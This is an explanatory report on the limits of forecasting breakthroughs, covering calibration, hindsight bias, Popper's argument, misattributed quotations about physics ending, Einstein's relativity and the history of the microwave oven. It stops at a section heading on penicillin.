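# Why scientific and technological breakthroughs are hard to forecast

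## What it means to forecast a breakthrough

Forecasting in science and technology means stating in advance what researchers and engineers will find or build, and when. Governments do it when they decide which research to fund, companies when they choose what to develop, and scientists when they pick a problem to work on. Large advances have a reputation for being hard to forecast. Histories of nuclear energy, powered flight and the computer all include experts who thought the advance was impossible or far away, sometimes shortly before it happened.

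In this report, a breakthrough is a discovery or invention that opens possibilities its field did not have before. A battery that holds three per cent more charge than last year's model is a routine improvement. Discoveries are new findings about the world or about mathematics, such as the structure of DNA, while inventions are new devices, methods or systems, such as the communications satellite. Some breakthroughs involve both, as when biologists developed CRISPR gene editing from a discovery about the immune defences of bacteria.

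### Four separate questions

Someone who calls breakthroughs unpredictable may have any of four questions in mind:

- Will anyone ever achieve it?
- What exactly will it be, down to the principle or design that makes it work?
- When will it come?
- What will people use it for?

*Data-driven predictions in the science of science* (Clauset, Larremore and Sinatra, 2017), an essay on what can be learned about future research from publication and career data, uses a slightly different list: what scientists will discover, who will discover it, when and where. The "who" and "where" matter to a funding agency or a hiring committee. How a new technology will be used matters more to people preparing for it, but the list leaves that out.

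A forecaster can answer one of these questions well and another badly. Arthur C. Clarke, later a famous science-fiction writer, did so while he was a radio officer in the Royal Air Force. In *Peacetime Uses for V2*, a letter in *Wireless World* (1945), he proposed using rockets such as Germany's V2 to carry instruments into the upper atmosphere, and then a two-stage version to put about 100 pounds of instruments into orbit. He expected the first, and probably the second, within five or ten years. He thought satellites that circle the Earth once every 24 hours, and so stay above the same spot on the ground, were "perhaps half a century ahead". Three of them, evenly spaced, could relay television and microwave signals to the whole planet.

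By October, when Wireless World (1945) published his full article on the idea, Clarke had worked out the radius of the orbit (42,000 kilometres), suitable longitudes for the three stations and the transmitter power they would need. The stations would have living quarters, laboratories and a crew relieved by a regular rocket service. He had also brought his expected date forward. The atomic bomb had just become public, and he thought atomic-powered rockets were less than twenty years away.

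Clarke was right that geostationary communications satellites were possible, and UN News (2008) names Syncom 3, of 1964, as the first to fulfil his prediction. He was also right about the orbit and the relay principle, but he expected the satellites to have crews, and they carried nobody. His timing was far too cautious for communications satellites, which took nineteen years instead of half a century, and slightly too hopeful for the instrument satellite, which he expected by 1955 at the latest and which arrived with Sputnik in 1957. He was also wrong about what would shorten the wait, because the early communications satellites were launched on converted ballistic missiles, as Whalen recounts in *Communications Satellites*, a history for NASA.

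Clarke's forecast of how satellites would be used is harder to score. He wrote mainly about broadcasting. By the end of 1965 the first commercial satellite, Early Bird, had provided 80 hours of television, but it had also supplied 150 telephone half-circuits, and much of the early traffic on the system served NASA's own communications network. In the 1990s, Whalen still described broadcasting television directly from satellites to homes as a recurring idea that nobody had made a success of, for political, social and artistic reasons rather than technical ones. People can therefore quote Clarke accurately to argue either that he was a prophet or that he was wrong.

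### Calibration, base rates and medians

Nobody can now say whether Clarke's "perhaps" meant one chance in three or nine in ten. Forecasters who state probabilities avoid this ambiguity, and others can then score their accuracy over many forecasts.

The basic test is calibration, the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events occur. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 research projects a 10% chance of producing a breakthrough within five years. If ten do, she is well calibrated, even though she thought each success unlikely. If thirty do, her probabilities were too low. A single surprise is weak evidence for or against her calibration, because she expected about one project in ten to succeed.

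A well-calibrated forecast can still be nearly useless. Suppose a forecaster gives each of a hundred projects a 10% chance of success, and ten succeed. A colleague gives 40% to twenty of the projects, eight of which succeed, and 2.5% to the other eighty, two of which succeed. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only the colleague's forecast helps a funder choose between projects. Some claims that breakthroughs are unpredictable mean only that a forecaster may know roughly how many to expect but have no idea which ones.

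The 10% often comes from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. If one in ten comparable projects succeeded, 10% is a sensible starting point, to raise or lower as details come in. The difficulty is deciding which projects are comparable. In 1945 a cautious engineer could have classed Clarke's proposal with new radio relay systems, many of which had worked, or with plans for putting objects into orbit, none of which had. Breakthroughs are by definition unlike most of what came before them, so the choice of comparison often determines the forecast.

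When forecasting a date, forecasters usually report a median, the date they think the event is equally likely to come before or after. A group's median forecast is the middle answer among its members. A forecaster can give a median of 2040 without claiming that the event will happen that year. She may also see a one-in-ten chance that it comes before 2030 and a one-in-ten chance that it comes after 2100, so if it arrives in 2033, she was not obviously wrong. But if nearly all the events on a long list arrive well before their medians, the medians were too late.

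### Hindsight bias

All of this scoring needs forecasts written down before the event, because people are bad at remembering what they expected. After an event, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias.

In the classic 1975 experiments, Fischhoff gave students a 150-word account of the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings (Fischhoff, 2003, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of the original paper). Students who read only the account gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%. Others read the same account with an added sentence reporting that the British had won, and they gave it 57.2%, although they had been told to judge from the passage. False reports also raised estimates. Students told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those told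 no outcome.

Fischhoff ran 24 comparisons of this sort, using two historical events and two cases from psychotherapy. In every one, people gave an outcome a higher probability when they were told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Measured in odds, the increase was largest for outcomes that had seemed least likely beforehand, as breakthroughs usually do. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won thought it highly relevant that British officers had grown cautious after early defeats, while students who believed the Gurkhas had won thought it much less relevant. Someone tracing the origins of an invention similarly notices the precursors that led somewhere and overlooks the many that led nowhere. Asking people to set the outcome aside did not help much, and they still overestimated what they would have known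 without it.

People even misremember their own forecasts. Bernstein (2016) describes a study in which Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth collected predictions before President Nixon's 1972 visit to China and asked participants to recall them afterward. Those who had thought a meeting with Mao unlikely later recalled thinking it likely.

Later attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have given mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, from 2021, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The successful replication had 890 participants and found an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. The precaution of counting only forecasts recorded before the outcome takes little effort and does no harm if the bias is smaller than Fischhoff thought.

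### A scale from unexpected to expected

Clauset and colleagues placed 17 major advances on a line according to how unexpected each was, given what people already knew. The advances near the unexpected end include antibiotics, programmable gene editing and the cosmic microwave background (faint radiation left over from the early universe). Those near the expected end include the observation of gravitational waves (ripples in space-time), the structure of DNA and the sequence of the human genome. The other entries include calculus, the theory of evolution, the polio vaccine and microwave cooking.

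In the lecture slides *Prediction and its limits for scientific discovery*, Clauset (2021) calls a discovery expected when theory and evidence have accumulated and it fits with other ideas. A "normal" discovery has some surprising elements but fits partly within existing ideas. An unexpected one changes how people understand the world, or finds a novel use elsewhere. The last definition is a little awkward because it combines how surprising a finding was with how much came of it, and a very surprising finding can lead nowhere. In *Predicting discoveries*, Singer (2017) reports a clearer explanation from Sinatra, who said that finding the Higgs boson was like looking for the one missing piece of a puzzle, whereas penicillin was a piece with no puzzle around it.

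The historian of science Thomas Kuhn made the related argument that a discovery requires both an observation that something exists and a correct idea of what it is, in either order. The philosopher Samuel Schindler defends this view in *Scientific Discovery*. The idea came first for the Higgs boson. Peter Higgs and others worked out the underlying mechanism in 1964, and physicists at the CERN laboratory found the particle in 2012. The observation came first for the magnetic stripes on the Pacific sea floor, which Ronald Mason and Arthur Raff mapped in the late 1950s but could not explain. Other geologists explained them in 1963 by combining the recent hypotheses that new sea floor spreads outward from ocean ridges and that the Earth's magnetic poles have repeatedly switched. A forecaster in 1970 could have put a probability on finding the Higgs boson, but a forecaster in 1950 could hardly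 have put one on finding the stripes, because nobody had a reason to ask about them.

Even when a breakthrough is expected, though, some of the four questions stay open. In the 1970s, observations of two neutron stars orbiting each other convinced physicists that gravitational waves exist. In 1981 the physicist Kip Thorne bet a case of red wine that at least two groups would detect the waves before the year 2000, according to The Wire's *Scientists Claim Sensational Detection of Gravitational Waves and Herald New Era* (2016). The first detection came in September 2015. The waves came from black holes of 29 and 36 times the Sun's mass, which surprised astronomers, who had thought that black holes formed from stars had less than 20 times the Sun's mass. In 1995 Thorne also bet that theorists would not simulate merging black holes before the detectors caught their first signal, according to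 Caltech Magazine's *The Universe Has Spoken*. Frans Pretorius produced a complete simulation in 2005, ten years before the signal. Thorne says he was trying to goad the theorists into working harder, so this bet may not have been his honest estimate.

Clauset and colleagues drew up their scale after all 17 advances had happened, which left it open to hindsight bias, and other writers have sorted the same discoveries differently. Science First Hand's *Future of Science* uses four classes, running from discoveries that nobody could foresee to those that turned out exactly as predicted. It lists the cosmic microwave background among the predicted ones, because theorists had published the idea in 1948, yet elsewhere places it among those that scientists could have foreseen but did not. It also counts X-rays as foreseeable, while Nautilus' *Discovering the Expected* uses them as its example of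 an unexpected discovery. Some of this is carelessness, but some discoveries are hard to classify. Theorists had predicted the background radiation, but the two radio astronomers who detected it were not looking for it, so its class depends on whose expectations one measures.

The scale also includes only successes. It leaves out confident expectations that came to nothing, such as the atomic-powered rockets that Clarke expected by 1965, which have yet to put anything into orbit. A longer list of successes would not fix this. *Predictable serendipity*, a study of more than 750 major discoveries, including every Nobel-winning one, supports general statements in a way that 17 chosen examples cannot. Its main finding is that discoveries attributed to luck typically followed the first use of a powerful new tool, as when an improved microscope revealed cells. A forecaster could therefore expect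 a new instrument to reveal something, without knowing what, but this study also includes only successes.

### Where the difficulty might lie

Forecasts of breakthroughs can fail because of the nature of discovery or because forecasters make mistakes, and writers' choice of examples can make breakthroughs seem harder to forecast than they are. The ideas needed to describe the magnetic stripes did not exist in 1950, so a more careful forecaster would have done no better. Clarke's crew looks more like a forecaster's error. He had proposed an unmanned satellite that would broadcast its readings by radio eight months before he put people on his relay stations, so he already had the idea he needed. An author who collects famous surprises will find that breakthroughs are surprising, regardless of what share of all breakthroughs surprised people.

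The remedy depends on why breakthroughs are hard to forecast. Training, better incentives or pooling many people's judgments might correct forecasters' errors, but these measures cannot supply a concept that nobody has yet formed. If the examples of failed forecasts are misleading, the first step is to count how many forecasts came true among those collected before anyone knew the results.

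## Ideas that cannot be described before someone has them

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that missing concepts set a permanent limit on forecasting, and that logic alone could show it. He made the argument in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Historicism was his name for theories that claim to find laws or patterns in history and use them to predict its future. One of his main targets was Marx's theory that capitalism must collapse and give way to socialism. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, lists five steps, but three of them carry the argument:

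1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

From there Popper concluded that history can have no counterpart to theoretical physics, and that historicism fails.

Few people deny that knowledge influences history. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he expected population to outgrow the food supply. Later advances in farming and population control made his forecast wrong, even though it was not a forecast about science.

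Popper's argument depends on the claim that nobody can predict how knowledge will grow. His reason was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Someone who could state tomorrow's discovery in full, with the grounds for believing it, would already have made it. In *Can we predict the future course of history?*, naimisha_forest gives the example of the internet, which would have been part of the knowledge of 1957 if someone then had clearly understood what it was and how it would work.

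Popper admitted that this was not a proof. He published one later, in *The Open Universe* (1982). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the proof's conclusion is that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results, so no society can predict its own future knowledge. Roughly, a calculating machine could predict tomorrow's result only by doing tomorrow's calculation today, and it would then have reached the result today instead of predicting it.

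### Inventing the wheel by predicting it

The best-known illustration comes from Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981), which credits it to Popper. In the Old Stone Age, a woman predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. Her friend asks what a wheel is. She describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because she has just invented it. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict the invention of a radically new concept, because a forecaster would have to describe the concept, which amounts to inventing it.

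He needed the word "radically" because people had imagined flying machines long before anyone built one. He answered that anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can put the two together, so the concept of a flying machine was new but not radically new. He added that Jules Verne had no rational grounds for his predictions and was merely foretelling.

MacIntyre gave no test for telling a radically new concept from a new combination of old ones, and his example, the wheel, looks doubtful. People who have moved a heavy load on rolling logs already have much of the idea of a wheel. If the wheel is partly a combination of old ideas, his argument applies to fewer inventions than he supposed.

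The problem in the wheel story also matters less for inventions than for theories. The Stone Age speaker has the concept of a wheel, but she still needs an axle that turns without jamming. In the years between Clarke's articles and Syncom 3, a forecaster could sensibly ask when a geostationary satellite would work, what it would cost and who would pay, because the idea had already been described.

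MacIntyre's second argument was about mathematics. In 1936 the logician Alonzo Church showed that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement in a language rich enough for arithmetic, whether it is provable. MacIntyre inferred that no program could read everything mathematicians have proved so far and pick out unproved statements that they will prove within ten years. He concluded that the future of mathematics is unpredictable as a matter of logic.

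This does not follow, because Church ruled out a procedure that gives the right answer for every statement, while MacIntyre's program only has to pick out some. A mathematician can give a conjecture a 70% chance of proof by 2040 without claiming to have a decision procedure.

MacIntyre's historical example has a similar problem. He held that nobody could rationally have predicted the theorem that Alan Turing proved in the 1930s, or the computing research that depended on it. But Turing was answering a question that David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had published in 1928, and Church answered it independently in the same year as Turing. In 1930 a mathematician had good reason to expect an answer soon, but she could not have expected Turing to reach it by describing an imaginary machine, which then became the standard theoretical model of a computer.

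### What a forecaster can still say

Popper's argument therefore bears mainly on one of the four questions a forecaster can ask, which is what exactly the breakthrough will be. It has much less force against forecasts of whether or when anyone will solve a stated problem. Even the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who defended a version of the argument, saw no difficulty in predicting that scientists will make a certain discovery, only in predicting its details.

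Rescher treated this as a case of a general trade-off between how detailed a claim is and how certain we can be of it. Someone looking at a tree may guess that it is 25 feet high, be quite sure that it is between 20 and 30 feet, and be completely certain that it is between an inch and a hundred yards. Forecasters of science face the same trade-off, and they can nearly always be right if they are vague enough.

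He went further than Popper's slogan in thinking that future questions are as hidden as future answers. The ancients could not have wondered whether a sword contains carbon or conducts electricity, because they had neither concept. For the same reason, he thought nobody can estimate how much remains to be discovered. Geologists can estimate how much oil is left because they know the size of the Earth, but there is no such figure for knowledge.

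The astronomer Harlow Shapley offered some support for this in 1950. Jaki (2008) quotes him in *Science as Prediction and the Unpredictability of Science* as saying that hardly any of the questions put to doctoral candidates that year would have made sense to the great astronomers of 1900. His examples included quantum theory, cosmic rays, the expanding universe and Pluto.

Pluto does not belong on that list. Astronomers had found Neptune in 1846 from its pull on Uranus, and well before 1900 some were speculating about another planet further out, so they would have understood a question about Pluto. Jaki, a historian of science, makes a similar mistake when he says that in 1950 no leading astronomer would have predicted black holes, the cosmic background radiation or orbital telescopes. The idea of the background radiation was already in print by then. Lyman Spitzer had proposed a telescope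 in orbit in 1946, and Robert Oppenheimer and Hartland Snyder had calculated in 1939 that a heavy enough star would collapse without limit. Some discoveries do need concepts that earlier scientists lacked, but writers on this subject tend to overcount them.

Rescher also held that the more important an innovation is, the less predictable it is. He argued that unpredictability is part of what makes an innovation important, which comes close to making the claim true by definition. If "important" has its ordinary meaning, the claim has clear exceptions, such as the sequencing of the human genome, which was important but predictable.

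### Is the argument true only by definition?

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* makes a similar complaint about Popper. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that people will have later but don't have now, then by definition nobody has it now. The essay compares this to a professor who tells his class that they will miss some of the exam questions, because nobody can know the answer to a question whose answer they don't know. His reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any questions whose answers the students don't know.

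I think this objection mostly succeeds, and the trouble lies in Popper's word "anticipate".

If the word means "know in full", Popper's sentence is true by definition and has no bearing on forecasts. If it means "expect", the sentence is false, since physicists expected the Higgs boson for decades before they found it. The essay grants that unforeseen knowledge will probably go on shaping history as it has so far, but that conclusion comes from experience, while Popper claimed a result of pure logic.

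Eerik Lagerspetz defended Popper against some of his critics in the journal *Synthese* in 2004, but concluded that Popper's argument rests on a weak form of historicism. One reason to think so is that anyone who says new knowledge will continue to redirect history is making a general prediction about history.

Popper's argument was also aimed at historical prophecy, which is more ambitious than a probability forecast. He contrasted such prophecy with the prediction of eclipses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, while societies are neither. He accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. His argument also gives forecasters little reason to stop assigning probabilities, since giving a research programme a 30% chance of success by 2040 claims less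 certainty than predicting an eclipse.

### What physicists expected around 1900

Physics at the end of the nineteenth century is the usual example of experts who could not conceive of what was coming. The best genuine evidence is an 1894 speech at the University of Chicago by Albert Michelson, an American physicist famous for his measurements of light. In the speech, *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, he thought it probable that "most of the grand underlying principles have now been firmly established". He expected further progress to come chiefly from applying them rigorously. People who quote this often leave out the start of the quoted sentence, where he warned that it is never safe to say that physics has no more marvels in store.

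The speech is also the source of a famous remark that the future truths of physics lie in the sixth place of decimals. According to Today in Science History, Michelson credited it to an unnamed "eminent physicist". He made the point himself in *Light Waves and Their Uses* (1903), after listing discoveries that had come from small discrepancies, such as the discovery of argon from an anomaly in the weight of nitrogen. He added, in a sentence Quotewise reproduces, that anything that improves accuracy is "a possible factor in a future discovery". A colleague who first met Michelson at the 1894 ceremony also recalled, in a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, that the speech was about how refined measurement contributes to progress in physics.

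So Michelson was recommending precision as a way to find new things. He was wrong about the underlying principles, and Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays the following year without needing more precise measurements. But Michelson's most famous experiment supports his advice. In 1887 he and Edward Morley looked for signs of the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists believed carried light. The effect would have been about one part in a hundred million, but they did not find it, and relativity later explained why.

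Lord Kelvin, the leading British physicist of the time, supposedly said in 1900 that there was nothing new to discover in physics and that only more precise measurement remained. Today in Science History and Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson both looked for a printed source from the period and found none. BBVA OpenMind concludes that Kelvin never declared physics finished. The wording looks like a cruder version of Michelson's.

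In 1900 Kelvin gave a lecture about two "clouds" over the physics of heat and light. One was the failure to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. The other was a rule for how energy divides among the motions of molecules, which gave wrong values for the heat that gases absorb. Many textbooks replace this second problem with the radiation from hot bodies, and *Kelvin's clouds* (2021) counts twelve that do. The substitution makes Kelvin look more prophetic, because Max Planck's work on that radiation began quantum theory later the same year. Kelvin had correctly identified two places where existing theory failed, but he could not say what would replace it. The solutions turned out to need relativity and quantum mechanics.

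In a similar story about inventions, Charles Duell, the US commissioner of patents, supposedly declared in 1899 that "everything that can be invented has been invented". Sass (1989), in *A Patently False Patent Myth*, checked Duell's report for that year. In it, Duell showed that annual patents had risen from 435 in 1837 to 25,527 in 1899, and he asked Congress to improve the patent system. Sass also asked a company that had used the quotation in a 1985 advertisement where it came from. The company named two books, one from 1981 that gave no source and one from 1984 that cited the first.

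The legend is older than the quotation. During Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, Time told of a discouraged patent examiner who quit in 1870 because he thought nothing was left to invent. Eber Jeffery investigated in 1940 and found no official who had resigned for that reason. He found a possible origin in the 1843 report of an earlier commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, who wrote that the pace of progress seemed "to presage the arrival of that period when human improvement must end". Ellsworth was being rhetorical, and in the same report he listed fields where he expected more patents. Conversable Economist's *Exonerating Henry Ellsworth and Charles Duell, Former U.S. Commissioners of Patents* (2015) adds the sensible point that someone who thought invention was about to end would be unlikely to take the job.

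### Einstein in 1905

Albert Einstein was 26 and working at the Swiss patent office in Bern when he published the theory of special relativity in 1905. He had been a technical expert, third class, there since 1902. He had tried and failed to get a university post, but he had trained in physics at the Zurich Polytechnic and published five papers in *Annalen der Physik*, a leading physics journal, before 1905. The University of Zurich accepted his doctoral thesis that summer.

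Four of Albert Einstein's papers from 1905 became famous. In one, he proposed that light carries its energy in separate packets. In another, he explained that tiny particles in a liquid jitter because molecules hit them. He then set out special relativity, and in a short sequel he derived the equivalence of mass and energy.

Einstein's explanation of the jittering particles was less surprising than his idea that light comes in packets. Marian Smoluchowski independently published a similar explanation of the particles' motion in 1906, but nobody else had independently proposed light packets. Planck still treated that idea as a mistake in a 1913 letter recommending Einstein for the Prussian Academy of Sciences.

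Special relativity starts from two assumptions: the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity, and so is the speed of light. It follows that two observers in relative motion will disagree about times. If one moves at speed v relative to the other, an event at position x and time t for one happens, for the other, at time

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. Because x appears in the formula, two distant events that are simultaneous for one observer generally happen at different times for the other.

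The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had published equations equivalent to this in 1904, but he regarded t′ as a mathematical aid and kept a single true time. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré came closer. In 1900 he interpreted an earlier version of Lorentz's t′ as the time that moving observers would read if they set their clocks by exchanging light signals. On 5 June 1905 he presented a corrected version of Lorentz's equations in Paris, less than four weeks before Einstein's paper reached its journal. But Poincaré still believed in the ether and distinguished true time from apparent time, while Einstein abandoned both the ether and that distinction.

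The mathematics of special relativity was almost complete before anyone had the idea that made sense of it. In 1904 a well-informed forecaster could have expected someone to solve the ether problem within a decade or so, but she would probably have expected a better theory of the ether rather than a new account of time. According to Jaki, Einstein later acknowledged that others would have formulated special relativity without him.

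Einstein thought general relativity, his theory of gravity, was different. He began work on it in 1907 and finished in November 1915, after learning the geometry of curved spaces with help from his friend Marcel Grossmann. Few physicists were looking for a new theory of gravity, and the main evidence that one was needed was a tiny unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit. David Hilbert arrived at closely related equations the same month, but only after Einstein had lectured on his approach in Göttingen that summer.

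Jaki suggests that Hermann Weyl might have found general relativity if Einstein had not. This is hard to assess, since Weyl's work on gravity started from Einstein's theory. In the 1950s and 1960s, Suraj Gupta, Richard Feynman and others showed how to reach Einstein's equations from the quantum theory of particles, which is better evidence that someone else would have found the theory. However, they knew the answer they were aiming for, and without Einstein the theory might have come decades later.

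Einstein's job at the patent office is a separate surprise, about who made the discovery and where. In 1904 a list of people likely to solve the ether problem would have included Lorentz and Poincaré but not Einstein. That would matter to a university deciding whom to hire, but not to a forecaster asking only whether and when someone would solve the problem. The two surprises did not go together, since general relativity was harder to foresee than special relativity but came from a much more likely source. By 1915 Einstein was a professor in Berlin and a member of the Prussian Academy.

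## Findings made while looking for something else

Einstein was working on the problems he solved, but many other discoverers were looking for something else, or for nothing in particular. People usually call this serendipity. The English writer Horace Walpole coined the word in 1754 from a fairy tale about three princes of Serendip who kept making discoveries, "by accidents & sagacity, of things which they were not in quest of". It caught on slowly. The sociologist Robert Merton and his co-author Elinor Barber found only 135 uses in print over the next 200 years, according to *Modelling serendipity in a computational context* (2014).

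Merton gave the word "serendipity" a technical meaning in the 1940s. He used it for cases in which a researcher comes across an unanticipated, anomalous and strategic fact and uses it to develop a new theory or extend an old one. The fact is unanticipated because the research was meant to test something else, anomalous because it conflicts with accepted theory or other known facts, and strategic because it bears on some more general theory. Merton thought that whether a fact was strategic depended more on what the observer brought to it than on the fact itself.

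*Serendipity in Scientific Research* (Ross, Copeland and Firestein, 2024) divides serendipitous discovery into three parts: an accidental observation, someone who recognises that it is worth noting, and someone with the expertise and contacts to make the most of it. Its example is Jocelyn Bell, who noticed an odd trace in a radio telescope's output in 1967. She saw it several times before she followed it up, and it led to the discovery of pulsars, stars that emit regular pulses of radio waves.

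In 1958 the sociologists Bernard Barber and Renée Fox published an unusually clear case of two researchers noticing the same accident and only one following it up to an explanation. Lewis Thomas and Aaron Kellner, both American medical researchers, had independently injected rabbits with papain, an enzyme from papaya, and seen the rabbits' ears go limp. Neither could explain it at first, and both went on to other work. Thomas returned to the question years later and found that the enzyme had altered the cartilage in the ears, but Kellner never returned to it. Ross and colleagues take the case to show that funding and time mattered more than the surprising observation.

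A forecaster cannot know what an unanticipated observation will be, but she can find out who is about to get the kind of powerful new tool that lucky discoveries tend to follow. She can also find out how many people have the training to recognise an anomaly, though not which of them will be present when one appears. The means of following it up are even easier to see in advance. They include money, spare staff and sometimes a company that badly needs a new product, and people who tell serendipity stories tend to leave them out.

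### Four kinds of serendipity

For *Serendipity* (2016), Yaqub spent six months in the archive of Merton's notes and clippings and compiled 118 examples of serendipity. The paper sorts them into four types, based on whether the finder had a defined problem in mind and what the finding solved. The types are named after Walpole, Merton, the American science administrator Vannevar Bush and the economist Paula Stephan.

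| Type | Defined problem? | What the finding solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | Yes | A different problem | Pfizer was testing Viagra against angina when trials revealed its effect on erections |
| Mertonian | Yes | The same problem, by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear had sought heat-resistant rubber for years when a mixture of rubber and sulphur touched a hot stove |
| Bushian | No | A problem that already existed | Constantin Fahlberg was studying the chemistry of sugar when he noticed a sweet taste on his hands, which was saccharin |
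| Stephanian | No | A problem that came up later | Édouard Benedictus dropped a flask whose pieces stuck together, and later used the idea for safety glass in cars |

The Mertonian type matters most for forecasting. Someone who predicted that heat-resistant rubber would probably be invented would have been right, although nobody could have predicted the accident with the stove. The fact that a discovery involved an accident therefore does not show that it was unforeseeable.

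Yaqub admits that the boundaries are blurred. Goodyear seems to have had no particular aim if the story starts at the stove, but a single aim if it starts ten years earlier. Fahlberg had a broad remit, but a sugar importer was paying for the research.

Yaqub also describes four mechanisms. A theory can make an odd result stand out, an observer can have unusual habits or instruments, an experimenter can make a mistake, and a network of contacts can carry an observation to someone able to use it. A rough statistical test showed no clear link between the four types and the four mechanisms (p = 0.28), but the examples were unverified, so the result is weak evidence. One example is the story that Percy Spencer invented the microwave oven because of something he had forgotten in his pocket. Merton had written reminders in the margins to check whether stories were authentic, but he rarely managed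 to. For Yaqub's classification, the examples only needed to be plausible.

### The microwave oven

In the usual version, Spencer was testing equipment at Raytheon, an American electronics company, when a candy bar melted in his pocket. He was standing near a magnetron, the vacuum tube that produces microwaves for radar. He tried popcorn next, and within months he and his colleagues had built a microwave oven. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, dates the melted chocolate to 1946. Reader's Digest published a similar story in 1958, in which Spencer accidentally leaned against an open waveguide, a metal pipe that carries microwaves.

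The date given for Spencer's discovery cannot be right, because he filed his first patent on cooking with microwaves on 8 October 1945. The story about the candy bar is doubtful too. In a company history that Raytheon commissioned, Spencer was instead so intrigued by the heating that he sent out for popcorn, and an egg exploded. W. C. Brown, P. Derby and N. Alstad, who all worked under Spencer, remembered a gradual process with no single moment of discovery, in which many people felt warmth near the tubes and tried things out, partly by chance and partly on purpose. Spencer's contribution was still important, because he had the standing to get the company to act.

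People had also known for years that radio waves heat things. In the 1930s doctors warmed patients' tissues with short radio waves. According to IEEE Spectrum, Westinghouse cooked steak and potatoes at the 1933 Chicago World's Fair between two metal plates connected to a 10-kilowatt transmitter. By 1940 a firm in Richmond, Virginia, was using radio waves to harden the glue in plywood. Spencer's patent differed in proposing waves about 10 centimetres long, much shorter than Westinghouse's, which were several metres long. He argued that heating becomes intense and efficient when the wavelength is close to the size of the food.

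Raytheon also had a commercial motive. The market for microwave tubes collapsed when the war ended, and General Electric, Westinghouse, RCA and Raytheon all became interested in microwave heating. Tube makers had looked for heating business during the Depression, and they did so again after the Pentagon cut its orders in 1962. A forecaster in 1945 could have known about the steak, the plywood and the fall in demand for tubes, and could reasonably have predicted that somebody would soon try to sell microwave heating, even without hearing about the candy bar. She might have guessed the wrong product, because the early patents of Raytheon's competitors were for industrial jobs such as heating tyres. But in 1947 General Electric described a prototype oven for warming frozen meals in restaurants, and Raytheon began selling its own oven, the Radarange.

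Specialists doubted that microwaves would be much good for food. The heat that an electric field produces in each unit of volume is

P = σE²,

where E is the strength of the field inside the food and σ is the food's effective conductivity. Too strong a field causes sparks, so a designer wants σ to be high. In many materials σ rises with frequency, and microwaves can then do the same heating with a much weaker field than ordinary radio waves need. In 1949 T. M. Shaw and J. A. Galvin published an analysis of vegetables, based on measurements at up to 44 megahertz. They judged that going to microwave frequencies was unlikely to reduce the necessary voltage by much, a conclusion that follows if σ stays roughly constant. They also expected trouble with thawing. Food conducts far better once it melts, so the parts that thaw first go on to heat fastest.

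They were right about thawing, as defrosting mince in a microwave oven shows. But their reasoning about voltage relied on data for much lower frequencies than microwave ovens use. Raytheon's ovens came to use 2,450 megahertz, more than fifty times the highest frequency measured. General Electric's engineers had already reported in 1947 that sparking was much less of a problem in their oven than at frequencies below 40 megahertz.

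The first microwave ovens worked, but hardly anyone bought them. According to IEEE Spectrum, the prototype stood almost 2 metres tall and weighed about 340 kilograms, and Raytheon's Radarange sold for about $5,000. Tappan brought out a home model in 1955 at around $1,200. Robert Decareau, a food technologist who had worked on the ovens at Raytheon, thought it extremely doubtful that the business came close to breaking even in its first ten to fifteen years. He credited its survival to Charles Francis Adams, Raytheon's president, who kept backing it.

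In January 1965 the engineer E. W. Herold published a review of the future of electron tubes. He thought microwave cooking was "still a long way" from the advances in tubes and marketing needed to make it universal, and he wanted a new kind of tube, as simple as a fluorescent lamp. He was more hopeful about industrial heating, for which he considered existing equipment adequate.

Raytheon, which already had a prototype of a cheap magnetron from New Japan Radio, bought the refrigerator maker Amana in 1965. Two years later Amana launched a $495 countertop microwave oven that ran on ordinary American household current. Sales in the United States rose from fewer than 10,000 ovens a year in the early 1960s to more than a million in 1975, and by 1997, IEEE Spectrum reports, 90 per cent of American households had one. In 1967 the trade press was also predicting a new $200 million market for industrial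 microwave heating, but sales in 1977 came to about $4 million. The Californian companies that tried to build that market lost many millions of dollars, and all their potato-chip dryers failed.

Herold therefore had the two markets the wrong way round, although he was right that beaming power by microwave and nuclear fusion were both decades away. Some people in the industry predicted the home oven better. In 1966 the journalist J. B. Brinton, drawing on the views of a man at Tappan, wrote that home cooking could be a market for two million tubes within ten years. His estimate was close, since Japanese buyers took about 1.5 million ovens in 1974 and American buyers over a million in 1975. Norman Moore of Litton, another tube company, also expected the home market to grow. But insiders were not a reliable guide, since Moore's colleague Paul Crapuchettes suggested that same year that microwaves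 might soon be used to mine gold and demolish old buildings.

Whatever happened near the magnetrons in 1945 had little effect on when people got microwave ovens at home. Home ovens took another 22 years, and the timing depended mainly on price. A magnetron for a home oven cost $360 to $400 in 1966, and around 1980 manufacturers could buy one for less than $25.

### Penicillin and the cosmic background radiation

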